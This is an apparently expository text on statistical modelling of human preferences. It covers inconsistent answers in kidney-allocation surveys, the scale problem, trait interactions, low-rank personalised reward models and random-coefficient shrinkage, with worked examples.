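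Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied inconsistency in decisions about kidneys. In each of ten sessions over two weeks, they asked participants to choose one patient from each of 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and attributes shuffled to disguise the repetition. The researchers ran two studies with different attributes, and analysed answers from the 19 people in the first and 52 in the second who had answered at least half the questions.

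On easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1 percent of the time. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report a rate of around 10 to 18 percent, although the averages they list for individual pairs range only from about 10 to 14 percent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs, and some chose almost at random on the controversial ones.

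For one controversial pair of patients, more than half of the disagreement was a lasting difference between people. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant, had waited five years for a kidney and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose A 53 percent of the time, so two people would disagree about half the time. The published average and spread of individual consistency imply that one person's answers on two occasions would differ only about 20 percent of the time.

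Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to each person's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 80 percent of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time. The researchers were surprised that the difference was so small. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the models from single sessions used at most 60 answers each, while the models of different people used answers from all their sessions and so contained less random error. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, the models from different sessions still agreed only 89 percent of the time.

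A larger study produced similar rates of inconsistency. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, described each patient with eight attributes and showed six of the pairs of patients twice in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. These 404 departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair. The rate was lowest when nearly all the attributes favoured the same patient.

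A 20 percent rate is higher than it sounds, because the researchers defined a person's usual answer as whichever answer the person gave more often. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would depart from their usual answer only 34 percent of the time on average.

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models predicted people's remaining answers. They grouped participants by how consistently they answered the repeated questions and by how closely models fitted to each of their sessions agreed with one another. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everybody's answers, but this model made more errors in every group.

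Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20 percent of the time. High prediction error for inconsistent people therefore does not prove that the model has learned their preferences incorrectly.

### Wavering and changed minds

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers used to train AI models do not reflect preferences. They cite research on opinion surveys in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also found examples in data about chatbots. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One PluriHarms participant rated the harm of two very similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100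 and 0.

Such examples are hard to explain as considered judgements, but they are extreme cases. PRISM participants also rated each opening response beside up to three others, so the reply to "Hello" may have been shown with better responses on some occasions than on others.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from PluriHarms and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped the majority's verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent. They report 18.6 percent for removing the more inconsistent raters, but that figure seems to also count the 11 verdicts that flipped when they used only the less consistent half, which makes 28 of 150. Li and colleagues had selected the requests to include many borderline cases, where verdicts flip easily, so the rate would probably be lower in an ordinary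 dataset.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a mild request as less harmful than a dangerous one may therefore count as more inconsistent than someone who rates both the same.

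Raters who scored as more consistent gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it does not average out. But if the consistency measure partly reflects how people rate, removing the "inconsistent" raters would remove many people who are lenient for good reasons, and make the results stricter.

In the PluriHarms analysis, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among the 97 raters, so developers could not use them to screen out inconsistent people. Clayton and colleagues used questions that people answered twice, and found that younger, male and non-white respondents were often less reliable. The pattern across types of respondents was very similar in two separate samples. Their evidence is better because repeated answers measure inconsistency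 directly, and it suggests that the PluriHarms result may not hold elsewhere.

Even real inconsistency is not always a reason to discard answers. If someone chooses A over B 75 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 1.1 units, which is still a preference, though a weak one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many cases, but object that the model would treat a person with no opinion, or one who reacts to irrelevant wording, in the same way.

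The kidney studies mostly support weak preferences as an explanation for inconsistent answers. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to confirm each answer before it became final. On the repeated pairs, people went back less than 2 percent of the time, so few of them seem to have clicked on the wrong patient. On the controversial pairs, people took longer to give answers that differed from their usual ones. They were also less consistent when their own weights put the two patients close together, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days while following the same principles.

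Clayton and colleagues found less connection between inconsistency and the question asked. Across 48 pairs of news articles, they saw no clear pattern in which pairs people answered inconsistently. Unlike the easy kidney pairs, which were easy for nearly everyone, a news pair that was a close call for one reader may have been an easy choice for another, so the differences cancelled out.

People may also change their minds. A person who favours the lighter drinker in the first week and the heavier drinker in the second may have been wavering all along, or may have thought about the question and come to a new view. Averaging the answers makes sense if the person was wavering, but if they changed their mind, it produces a preference they never held.

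The timing of repetitions can help separate these explanations. Wavering should affect answers given an hour apart as much as answers given a week apart, while changed minds should matter more as time passes. Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). In one of the surveys by Clayton and colleagues, people repeated 79.5 percent of their choices between political candidates after about a week. That rate is no lower than the rates for questions repeated within minutes in their other surveys, so wavering probably causes most inconsistency over a week.

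The reason a person's answers change may also matter. Many of the more stable participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer attributes in later sessions. They may have worked out what they considered important, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would favor their earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

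### Why noisy groups seem to care less

Inconsistency also complicates comparisons between groups. Small weights may reflect either weak preferences or noisy answers, so a noisy group can look as if it cares less about everything. If its answers become twice as noisy, all its estimated weights halve. Researchers call this the scale problem.

The table shows three imaginary groups that answer questions about kidney patients. The noisy group has the same preferences as the steady group but twice as much noise. The third group has the same amount of noise as the steady group but puts half as much weight on a patient's age.

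| | Steady group | Noisy group | Group that cares less about age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated weight on being young | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated weight on rare drinking | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Estimated weight on having no cancer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight on youth divided by weight on drinking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Chance of choosing a young patient over an otherwise identical old one | 92% | 77% | 77% |
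| Chance of choosing a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker | 69% | 60% | 40% |

If the survey varied only age, the noisy group would look the same as the group that cares less about age, because both choose the younger patient 77 percent of the time. The ratio of the youth weight to the drinking weight distinguishes them. Noise shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1.5 in the noisy group, but it falls to 0.75 in the group that cares less about age. As the last row shows, noise moves a group's choices towards an even split without changing which patient the majority prefers, while a real difference in weights can reverse the majority.

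Boerstler and colleagues dealt with the problem by rescaling each person's weights so that their squares added up to 1, which keeps the ratios between the weights but discards their overall size. As a result, someone who answers almost at random ends up with weights that look as definite as anyone else's. Rescaling also means that a lower weight on one attribute raises the weights on the others, so the group that cares less about age would seem to care more about drinking than the steady group, although both groups gave drinking the same weight before rescaling.

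Ratios also cannot distinguish a noisy group from one that cares half as much about everything, because the two produce identical choices. They do not show where the noise comes from either. A pooled model counts disagreement as noise, so a group whose members hold firm but opposing views may have small weights. Asking the same people the same questions again would show whether the noise comes from disagreement or inconsistency.

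Clayton and colleagues describe a version of the scale problem that does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. They measure an attribute's effect as the change in the share of people who choose an option when the attribute changes. If people depart from their true preference at a rate of τ, every measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ. Suppose an attribute has a true effect of 30 percentage points in a group that departs 5 percent of the time, and 36 points in a group that departs 20 percent of the time. The measured effects will be 27 and 21.6 points, which puts the groups in the wrong order. Dividing them by 0.9 and 0.6 restores the true effects.

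They applied this correction to 1,870 comparisons between subgroups in the eight experiments they had rerun. It widened the gap between the groups in 82 percent of cases, narrowed it in 12 percent and reversed it in 5 percent. For example, Arias and Blair (2022) had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed.

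The correction assumes that departures are unrelated to people's preferences, and its simplest form uses one value of τ for all questions. That seems reasonable for the surveys Clayton and colleagues studied. In the kidney studies, though, departures were more than ten times as common on controversial pairs as on easy ones, so a single value would overcorrect the easy pairs and undercorrect the controversial ones.

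### Different readings of the same word

Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently, not because their preferences differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Suppose a grieving user receives one response that lists local support groups and another that offers sympathy. Two raters might agree that the first is more informative and the second more comforting, but give opposite answers when asked which is more helpful.

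Repeating the question will not reveal the problem, because each rater can apply their own definition consistently. Both raters might prefer sympathy if they were grieving themselves, but a model with personal weights would still fit their different answers well, and its developers might conclude that one wants information and the other wants comfort. Personalising the chatbot would then give one of them something they don't want, so it would be better to rewrite the question.

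Researchers therefore have to find out how people understand a question. Clayton and colleagues recommend testing a draft on a small group, then asking each person what they took every question to mean. In Community Alignment, participants explained their choices in 44 percent of comparisons, and these explanations can show what they were judging. Li and colleagues gave an example for each end of their harm scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and one about child trafficking at 100. This helps people use the numbers in a similar way, although they may still disagree about what counts as harm in between.

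Statistical checks can also help. If two groups give similar answers to most questions about a quality but differ sharply on one, that question may mean something different to each group. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The check works only if most of the questions mean the same thing to everyone. If the two groups interpret "helpful" differently throughout the survey, there may be no questions with a shared meaning to use for comparison.

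It can also be hard to separate how people interpret a question from what they prefer, since someone may take "helpful" to mean comforting because they value comfort. To help separate the two, a researcher could ask more specific questions, such as which response is more informative, which is more comforting, and which the person would rather receive. If the two raters agree on all three, their original disagreement was about what "helpful" means. If they agree on the first two but differ on the third, they have different preferences.

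## Making preferences depend on a person's traits

Some disagreement between respondents usually remains after a researcher has allowed for inconsistent answers and rewritten ambiguous questions. One way to model it is to let the weights depend on respondents' recorded traits, so that a patient's youth, for example, can matter more to some respondents than to others. The model does this with interaction terms, which multiply a respondent's trait by an option's attribute.

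### Why traits alone cancel out

Let z be a respondent's trait, such as 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else. With two attributes, the utility of patient A for this respondent is

U_A = w₁x_A1 + w₂x_A2 + cz + b₁zx_A1 + b₂zx_A2

The first two terms contain the common weights, as in a pooled model. The term cz is the effect of the trait alone, and the last two terms are the interactions. Patient B's utility has the same form. The respondent is the same person whichever patient they consider, so cz appears in both utilities and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

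U_A − U_B = (w₁ + b₁z)(x_A1 − x_B1) + (w₂ + b₂z)(x_A2 − x_B2)

A trait can therefore affect a choice only by changing the weight of an attribute. People over 60 may feel more generous towards every patient, but a survey that makes them choose between two patients cannot reveal this generosity. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives respondents' age as an example of a trait that a model can include only if the trait interacts with the options.

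Analysts can easily miss this because software will often report a coefficient anyway. Suppose an analyst predicts whether each respondent chose the patient on the left, and adds the respondent's age as a separate predictor. The coefficient for age shows whether older people choose the left-hand patient more often, whoever that patient is, so it measures an interaction between age and position on the screen. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists this kind of positional bias among the factors that can change from one comparison to the next.

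Ratings don't have this limitation. Someone who rates responses one at a time may rate them all harshly, and a trait that predicts harshness will improve predictions of the ratings. The same trait may not help predict which of two responses the person would choose.

When the options are familiar names, such as political parties, and the researcher has no list of their attributes, a trait needs a separate effect for each option. Schauberger and Tutz (2017), in *BTLLasso*, use a survey of 2,003 people before the German election of 2013, with ratings of five parties converted into comparisons. Their model gives gender a different effect on each party's appeal. Raising all five effects by the same amount would change no comparison, so they must add up to zero, and each trait therefore adds four free parameters.

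Cattelan's main example is similar. Researchers asked 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics to choose between pairs of foreign universities for a semester abroad. The model includes an interaction between speaking good French and the university being in Paris. Its estimates imply that a management student who speaks good English but not French would choose Paris over London 19 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if the student also speaks good French. In the model, speaking French makes no difference to a choice between Milan and Stockholm.

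### Older and younger respondents

For example, suppose being young adds 2.0 to a patient's utility and rarely drinking adds 1.0, but for respondents over 60 being young adds 1.2 less, or 0.8. A young heavy drinker and an old light drinker need the same kidney. For younger respondents, the young patient's utility is higher by 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that patient a 0.731 chance of being chosen. For older respondents, the difference is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the young patient's chance is 0.450.

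| First patient | Second patient | Chance that younger respondents choose the first | Chance that older respondents choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, drinks often | Old, drinks rarely | 0.731 | 0.450 |
| Young | Old, drinks the same amount | 0.881 | 0.690 |
| Young, drinks rarely | Old, drinks often | 0.953 | 0.858 |
| Drinks rarely | Same age, drinks often | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The same interaction of −1.2 lowers the first patient's chance by 28 percentage points in the top row, by 19 and 9 points in the next two, and not at all in the last. Traits matter most when the choice is close and the patients differ on the relevant attribute. Noisier answers from older people could not produce this pattern, because noise would also have reduced the weight they give to drinking.

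If half the respondents are over 60, about 59 percent overall will choose the young heavy drinker. A pooled model would predict a modest majority for that patient, although most older respondents choose the other patient.

A model with interactions also helps when the sample does not match the population. Suppose 20 percent of the sample is over 60, but 40 percent of the population is. Reweighting to match the population lowers the predicted share for the young heavy drinker from 67 percent to 62 percent. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which developers collect judgements mostly from college students and then offer the chatbot to preschool children. Reweighting works for the kidney survey because the sample includes some older people. If the chatbot's developers have no judgements from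 young children, their model can only extrapolate from the ages in its data.

The common weights depend on how the analyst codes the trait. If z is 0 for younger respondents and 1 for older ones, the common weight on youth is 2.0, the weight for younger respondents. If z is −½ and ½ instead, the common weight is 1.4, halfway between the two groups' weights. The interaction (−1.2) and all the predictions are the same under both codings, but someone who reads only the common weights could draw different conclusions.

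Small (2005), in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, reports an interaction from a study of drivers who could pay to use express lanes on a congested motorway. The study measured unreliability as how many minutes longer than usual a bad journey takes. The weight on each minute was −0.159 for women. The interaction for men was +0.074, which makes their weight −0.085, or 53 percent of the women's. Small rightly calls the evidence tentative. The interaction had a standard error of 0.046, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.016 to 0.164. If we take the women's weight as given, men might dislike unreliability slightly more than women do, or might not mind it at all.

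### Separate models, interactions and shrinkage

A researcher could fit separate models to older and younger respondents instead of using interactions. This is simple and lets every weight differ between the groups. For a single trait with two values, it gives the same weights as one model in which the trait interacts with every attribute. The single model makes it easier to test which weights differ, and it lets the researcher leave out interactions that seem unnecessary.

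Separate models become impractical when there are several traits. Five traits with two values each define 32 groups, so a survey the size of the kidney study would have about nine people per group. With eight attributes, the separate models would contain 256 weights. A model with interactions needs only 48 numbers: eight common weights and 5 × 8 = 40 interactions. It needs fewer because it assumes that the effects of traits add up, so that being over 60 changes the weight on youth by the same amount for men and women. The researcher can relax this assumption by adding terms that multiply two traits and an attribute together, each of which requires another number.

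Cattelan describes a compromise by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis. Their method tests whether people with different traits have different preferences, splits the sample where the evidence is strongest, and repeats the test within each part. It can find a cut-off such as age 60 without the researcher specifying it in advance. The researcher must set a minimum group size and a strict enough test, or the method will keep splitting on chance differences.

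Theory can sometimes replace the search. One model of commuting around San Francisco that Small describes divides the cost of each journey by the traveller's wage. In this model, someone who earns twice as much gives each dollar half the weight, so only one number is needed for cost. Schauberger and Tutz similarly use a formula for the German voters, who placed themselves and each party on a scale from fighting climate change to protecting economic growth. The distance between voter and party can enter the model as an attribute with a single weight. These shortcuts greatly reduce the data needed if the theory is right, but the wage formula would be wrong for high earners who are careful with money.

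Multilevel models take another approach. They give each group its own weights, but treat those weights as draws from a common distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. This is called shrinkage. Suppose the weight on youth averages 1.8 across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A group of ten people produces an estimate of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.6. The multilevel estimate averages the two figures, counting each in inverse proportion to its squared uncertainty:

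(0.4/0.6² + 1.8/0.3²) / (1/0.6² + 1/0.3²) = 1.52

With 360 people in the group, the standard error would be about 0.1, and the multilevel estimate would be 0.54. If the model also includes traits, it pulls each group's estimate towards the value predicted by the group's traits instead of towards the overall average.

Shrinkage can also apply to the interactions. The software in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) assumes that the effects of traits are probably near zero, and estimates larger effects only as far as the data justify them. The traits need to be on similar scales, because an effect per year of age is much smaller than an effect per decade. Schauberger and Tutz add a penalty for large or numerous effects, which can remove weak ones entirely.

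The drawback is that shrinkage treats a small group with unusual preferences much like a small group whose data are unrepresentative by chance. If the ten people above really have a weight of 0.4, the multilevel model's estimate of how much they care about youth is almost four times the true value. The shrunken estimates will still be more accurate on average across groups, but the errors will be mainly in the estimates for small minorities.

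The disadvantage of separate models depends on how many answers each one is fitted to. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) took this approach to its limit in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, fitting a model to each person. They used two sets of choices between kidney patients, from 30 and 80 people who had each answered at least 300 times. They tested three algorithms on each dataset. In five of the six comparisons, the separate models predicted held-out choices 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points better than one shared model, and in the sixth they did 1.0 point worse. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models consistently did better, which slightly overstates this result. The comparison may understate the differences between people, because the data included respondents' locations, which could have helped the shared model tell some of them apart.

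Separate components did worse in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), which predicted whether each of more than 2,000 raters would call a comment hateful. Many of the raters had given only about 20 answers. A network with a separate output layer for each rater had an F1 score of 0.608. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) A network that shared all its layers and took the raters' traits as input scored 0.687.

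### Low-rank tables

We can arrange the 40 interactions in a table, with a row for each trait and a column for each attribute. The model in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) combines such a table with a common utility for each option. In one of the paper's examples, about sushi, a diner's salary may change the weight on price but not the weight on how heavy the food is. The salary row would then have a large entry for price and one close to zero for heaviness.

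When there are many traits and attributes, researchers often assume that the table has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. A table of rank one has only one pattern, so every trait must change the weights in the same proportion. If respondents over 60 put 1.2 less weight on youth and 0.6 less on good health, then religious respondents who put 0.4 less on youth must put 0.2 less on health. A table of rank two has two patterns, which each trait can mix differently. One pattern might concern how long a patient will benefit from the kidney, and the other how responsible patients are for their illness.

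For five traits and eight attributes, two patterns require 2 × 8 = 16 numbers, and the traits' shares of each pattern require another 2 × 5 = 10. Four of these 26 numbers are redundant, because we can replace the two patterns with mixtures of themselves and adjust the traits' shares to produce the same table. This leaves 22 free numbers instead of 40, in addition to the eight common weights. In general, a table of rank r with m traits and n attributes has (m + n)r − r² free numbers. Because different pairs of patterns can produce the same table, labels for the patterns, such as "responsibility", are partly the researcher's interpretation.

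The saving is much larger in reward models for chatbots, where the attributes are usually numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response. Lee and colleagues mention a reward model with 4,096 such attributes. Combining these with twenty traits would require 81,920 interactions, but a table of rank three would need only 12,339 free numbers.

Lee and colleagues write the reward as

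reward = traits × table × response features

The table can include the common weights if one of the "traits" is the number 1 for everybody. The formula covers several simpler models. If that constant is the only trait, the model is pooled. If each trait marks membership of a group, every group has its own weights. If the whole table, including the common weights, has rank one, people can differ only in a multiplier on a shared utility, which some models use to represent noisier answers.

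To fit the table, Lee and colleagues first estimate it without a limit on its rank. They then write it as the product of a trait part and an attribute part, and improve each in turn while holding the other fixed. They use a second portion of the data to refine the estimates. When the system chooses a response, it lowers the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain, so that it doesn't pick one just because its reward was overestimated. Lee and colleagues prove that the reward lost through estimation error falls as the number of answers grows, and that their bound on this loss depends on (m + n)r instead of the full m × n.

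In simulations with 20 traits and 29 features, the method lost less reward than two alternatives that ignored the low-rank structure. Its advantage was largest when the true rank was one and shrank as the rank rose. The researchers also tested it on PersonalLLM, a public dataset with responses from eight language models to more than 10,000 prompts. The prompts and responses were real, but the users' traits were random numbers, and the researchers built the table of interactions to have low rank. These tests show that the method finds a low-rank table when one exists, but not whether real people's traits affect their preferences through only a few patterns.

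In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues present the low-rank model as one of several recent attempts to tailor rewards to individuals or groups. They argue that the harder problem for statisticians is deciding what to estimate: an average utility, a separate utility for each group or person, or a compromise that works tolerably for everyone.

### Traits as text

A language model can also take traits as text. A developer might put a description such as "a 67-year-old retired nurse from Ohio" before the prompt and the response, and train the model to predict which response that person would choose. The network combines the description with the response, so it can learn interactions without anyone listing them. The developer does not have to decide how to code occupations or religions, and can leave out any trait a person did not report. The text can include information that is hard to turn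 into numbers, such as the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for how an AI model should behave.

Terms that depend only on a person's traits still cancel out in these models. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in two lists, one describing the person and one describing the response, the person's numbers add the same amount to every response's reward, so they don't affect comparisons. For traits to affect comparisons, a layer before the weighted sum has to combine the two lists in some way other than addition.

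Zhang and Çöltekin compared several ways of supplying traits such as education, politics, age and race to a network that judged single comments. Traits alone can affect these judgments because some people are stricter about everything. One version coded each trait as a set of zeros and ones. A second turned the traits into numbers with the same language model that processed the comments. A third learned a new representation from the zeros and ones, moving raters closer together when they agreed about a comment and further apart when they disagreed.

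| How the network received traits | F1 score for hate speech | F1 score for toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Traits processed as text | 0.699 | 0.628 |
| Learned representation | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The advantage of text over zeros and ones is small compared with the variation between training runs, and it reversed with a different language model, BERT. The learned representation did best on both tasks. The evidence so far suggests that text is a convenient way to supply traits, but not clearly a more accurate one.

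A language model is also less transparent than a table of interactions. In the table, a hospital's ethics committee could see that a respondent's age changes the weight on a patient's youth by 1.2, and could set that entry to zero if it objected. A language model has no such entry. Researchers can change the description from "aged 67" to "aged 27" and see how the scores change, but the result applies only to the responses they try, and "elderly" might give a different answer from "aged 67". Zhang and Çöltekin's learned representation shows which groups of raters the network places far apart, but not how much weight each group gives to a particular attribute.

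A language model also starts with associations from its earlier training. It might predict that the retired nurse dislikes slang even if no older person in the survey ever judged a response containing slang. The prediction may be correct, and background knowledge is useful when data are scarce. But the prediction would be based on what other people have written about older people, not on the choices older people made. With a table of interactions, the researcher would at least notice that the entry had no data.

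### How trait models go wrong

An interaction measures how much a trait changes a weight. Estimating it as precisely as a pooled model estimates the weight itself takes about four times as many respondents if half of them have the trait, and about 11 times as many if a tenth do. In a survey of 289 people, a tenth is about 29. If each answers 28 questions, they make 812 choices, but these choices are not independent, because a few people with unusual views could affect a large share of them. Cattelan stresses that models should allow for this dependence, though the simplest ones do not.

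Very small groups can also produce absurd estimates. In a model of car ownership that Small describes, everybody with a high income happens to own a car. The fit keeps improving as the coefficient on high income grows, so the best estimate is infinite. The same would happen in a kidney survey if only three respondents were over 80 and they always chose the younger patient. Shrinkage keeps the estimate finite, and broader age groups would help too. A better solution is to recruit more people of the kind whose preferences the model estimates least precisely. Azari Soufiani and colleagues automate this by using the fitted model to calculate which combination of traits would be most informative, then asking someone who has it. In their experiments, at moderate sample sizes, this estimated the overall ranking more precisely than choosing people at random.

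Traits are often correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose almost all the respondents over 60 are religious and almost all the younger ones are not. The data may show that the older, religious group puts 1.2 less weight on youth, but age could account for all of this, or religion could, or each could account for half. These three explanations give nearly the same predictions for the people in the survey but different ones for a religious 25-year-old, whose weight on youth would be 2.0, 0.8 or 1.4 respectively. Lee and colleagues rule out the extreme version of this problem by assuming that no trait or feature is redundant. A researcher with real data has to check that assumption, and may need to seek out young religious people and older nonreligious people.

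An omitted attribute can make an interaction misleading. The kidney survey, for example, did not mention dependants. Respondents who had children might have assumed that a 30-year-old patient was more likely than a 70-year-old to have a young family. An interaction between being a parent and the patient's youth could then suggest that parents care more about youth, when they actually care more about whether the patient has children. The prediction would fail once the hospital told people which patients had dependants. The problem is probably worse for chatbot responses, because longer answers also tend to differ from shorter ones in detail, tone and caution.

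With 40 interactions, some are likely to look important by chance. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce two significant results on average, and at least one 87 percent of the time. Trying several age cut-offs makes false positives more likely. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict which raters were inconsistent, a few traits were statistically significant but had only small effects. A researcher can guard against false discoveries by naming a few expected interactions in advance, using a stricter threshold, or checking the results on people whose answers weren't used to fit the model.

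Even a precisely estimated interaction does not show that the trait causes the preference. In the kidney survey, the researchers could be fairly sure that a patient's age itself affected people's choices, because they had chosen the patients' ages, but they had no such control over the ages of the respondents. If older respondents put less weight on youth, the reason might be ageing, the period in which they grew up, or experience of illness. The model can therefore describe today's 70-year-olds without being able to predict what today's 30-year-olds will think in 40 years.

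The preference may even cause the trait. The Vienna students who spoke French were more likely to choose Paris, but some may have learned French because they wanted to live in France. Similarly, Small points out that adding car ownership to a model of commuting would make it fit better, but people may buy a car because they have decided to drive to work. Stated attitudes raise the same difficulty. A respondent who agrees that heavy drinkers are to blame for their illness will probably favour the light drinker, but that agreement is close to being another measure of the same preference. If the survey asks about blame after the choices, respondents may partly be justifying what they chose.

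## Modelling differences that no recorded trait explains

Two respondents of the same age, religion and politics may still disagree about who should get a kidney. A model that uses only recorded traits gives them the same weights and treats their disagreement as noise. A more general model writes respondent i's weight on an attribute as

w_i = w + bz_i + u_i

where w is the common weight, bz_i is the adjustment for the respondent's trait, and u_i is a personal remainder. Nobody records u_i, so the model has to infer it from the respondent's answers. Estimating every remainder separately would require 867 numbers for the kidney survey, so modellers assume that the remainders have some structure. They may follow a bell curve, take only a few distinct values, or combine a few patterns that everyone shares.

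### Random coefficients

A random-coefficients model treats each person's weights as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates the distribution instead of the individual weights. With three attributes, a normal distribution has nine parameters: three means, three variances and three covariances. The covariances show whether people who care a lot about one attribute also tend to care about another. Freedman's model of the kidney survey was of this type.

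To fit the distribution, the modeller needs the chance of each person's whole set of answers. If we knew the person's weights, we could multiply the chances of the separate answers. Since we don't, we average that product over the distribution f:

chance of one person's answers = ∫ P(first answer | w) × P(second answer | w) × … × f(w) dw

This integral generally has no exact formula, so a computer approximates it by simulation. It draws many sets of weights from the distribution, calculates the product for each draw, and averages the results. Suppose the weight on light drinking has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and one respondent chose the heavy drinker in all four questions where the patients differed only in drinking. The table uses five draws.

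| Drawn weight | Chance of choosing the heavy drinker once | Chance of doing so four times |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.646 | 0.1738 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.0052 |
| 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.0002 |
| 3.0 | 0.047 | 0.0000 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.0000 |
| Average | 0.218 | 0.0358 |

The simulated chance of this respondent's four answers is 3.6 percent. If the answers had come from four different people, it would have been 0.218⁴, or 0.2 percent, which is why the computer has to multiply the chances of one person's answers together before averaging. If everybody had a weight of exactly 2, the chance would be only 0.02 percent, so respondents like this one raise the estimated spread. The computer adds up the logarithms of the simulated chances for all respondents, then adjusts the mean and spread to make the total as high as possible.

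Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, add a second step to learn about individuals and apply it to households choosing an electricity supplier. After estimating the population's distribution, they work out which weights are likely for each customer given that customer's choices. In the example, each draw counts in proportion to how probable it makes the four answers. The draw of −0.6 gets 97 percent of the total, and the respondent's estimated weight is −0.55. But five draws are far too few. With thousands, the chance of the four answers settles at about 5.3 percent and the estimated weight at about −1.6.

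The assumed shape of the distribution matters too. A normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 implies that 16 percent of people favour heavy drinkers, even if none do. It also has a single peak, so it poorly describes a population split into two groups with opposing preferences. McFadden and Train proved that random-coefficients models can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes, but their result allows distributions other than the normal.

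### One person with few answers and one with many

When everything is roughly normal, a simple formula combines a person's traits with their answers. Let m be the weight the model expects from the person's traits, which is w + bz_i, and let s be the standard deviation of the personal remainders. Suppose the person's own answers, taken alone, give an estimate ŵ with a standard error of e. Apart from a constant, the log-probability that the true weight is w_i is then

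−(w_i − m)² / 2s² − (ŵ − w_i)² / 2e²

The first term penalises weights that are unusual for people with these traits, and the second penalises weights that fit the answers badly. The most probable weight is where the slope of this expression is zero:

(m − w_i) / s² + (ŵ − w_i) / e² = 0

Solving for w_i gives the shrinkage formula:

w_i = m + k(ŵ − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²)

The estimate starts at the value expected from the traits and moves a fraction k of the way towards the person's own answers. If people with the same traits hardly differ, s is small and the estimate stays close to where it started. Once the person has answered many questions, e is small and the estimate depends almost entirely on their answers.

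In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer is most informative when both options are equally likely to be chosen. If n such questions compare patients who differ by one unit of the attribute, e² is about 4/n. In the last section, respondents over 60 had an expected weight of 0.8 on a patient's youth. Suppose, for example, that personal remainders have a standard deviation of 0.5 and two respondents over 60 both give answers that suggest a weight of 2.0.

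| | Respondent with 4 answers | Respondent with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight expected from age | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimate from the respondent's own answers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard error of that estimate | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fraction k | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Combined estimate | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.45 | 0.22 |

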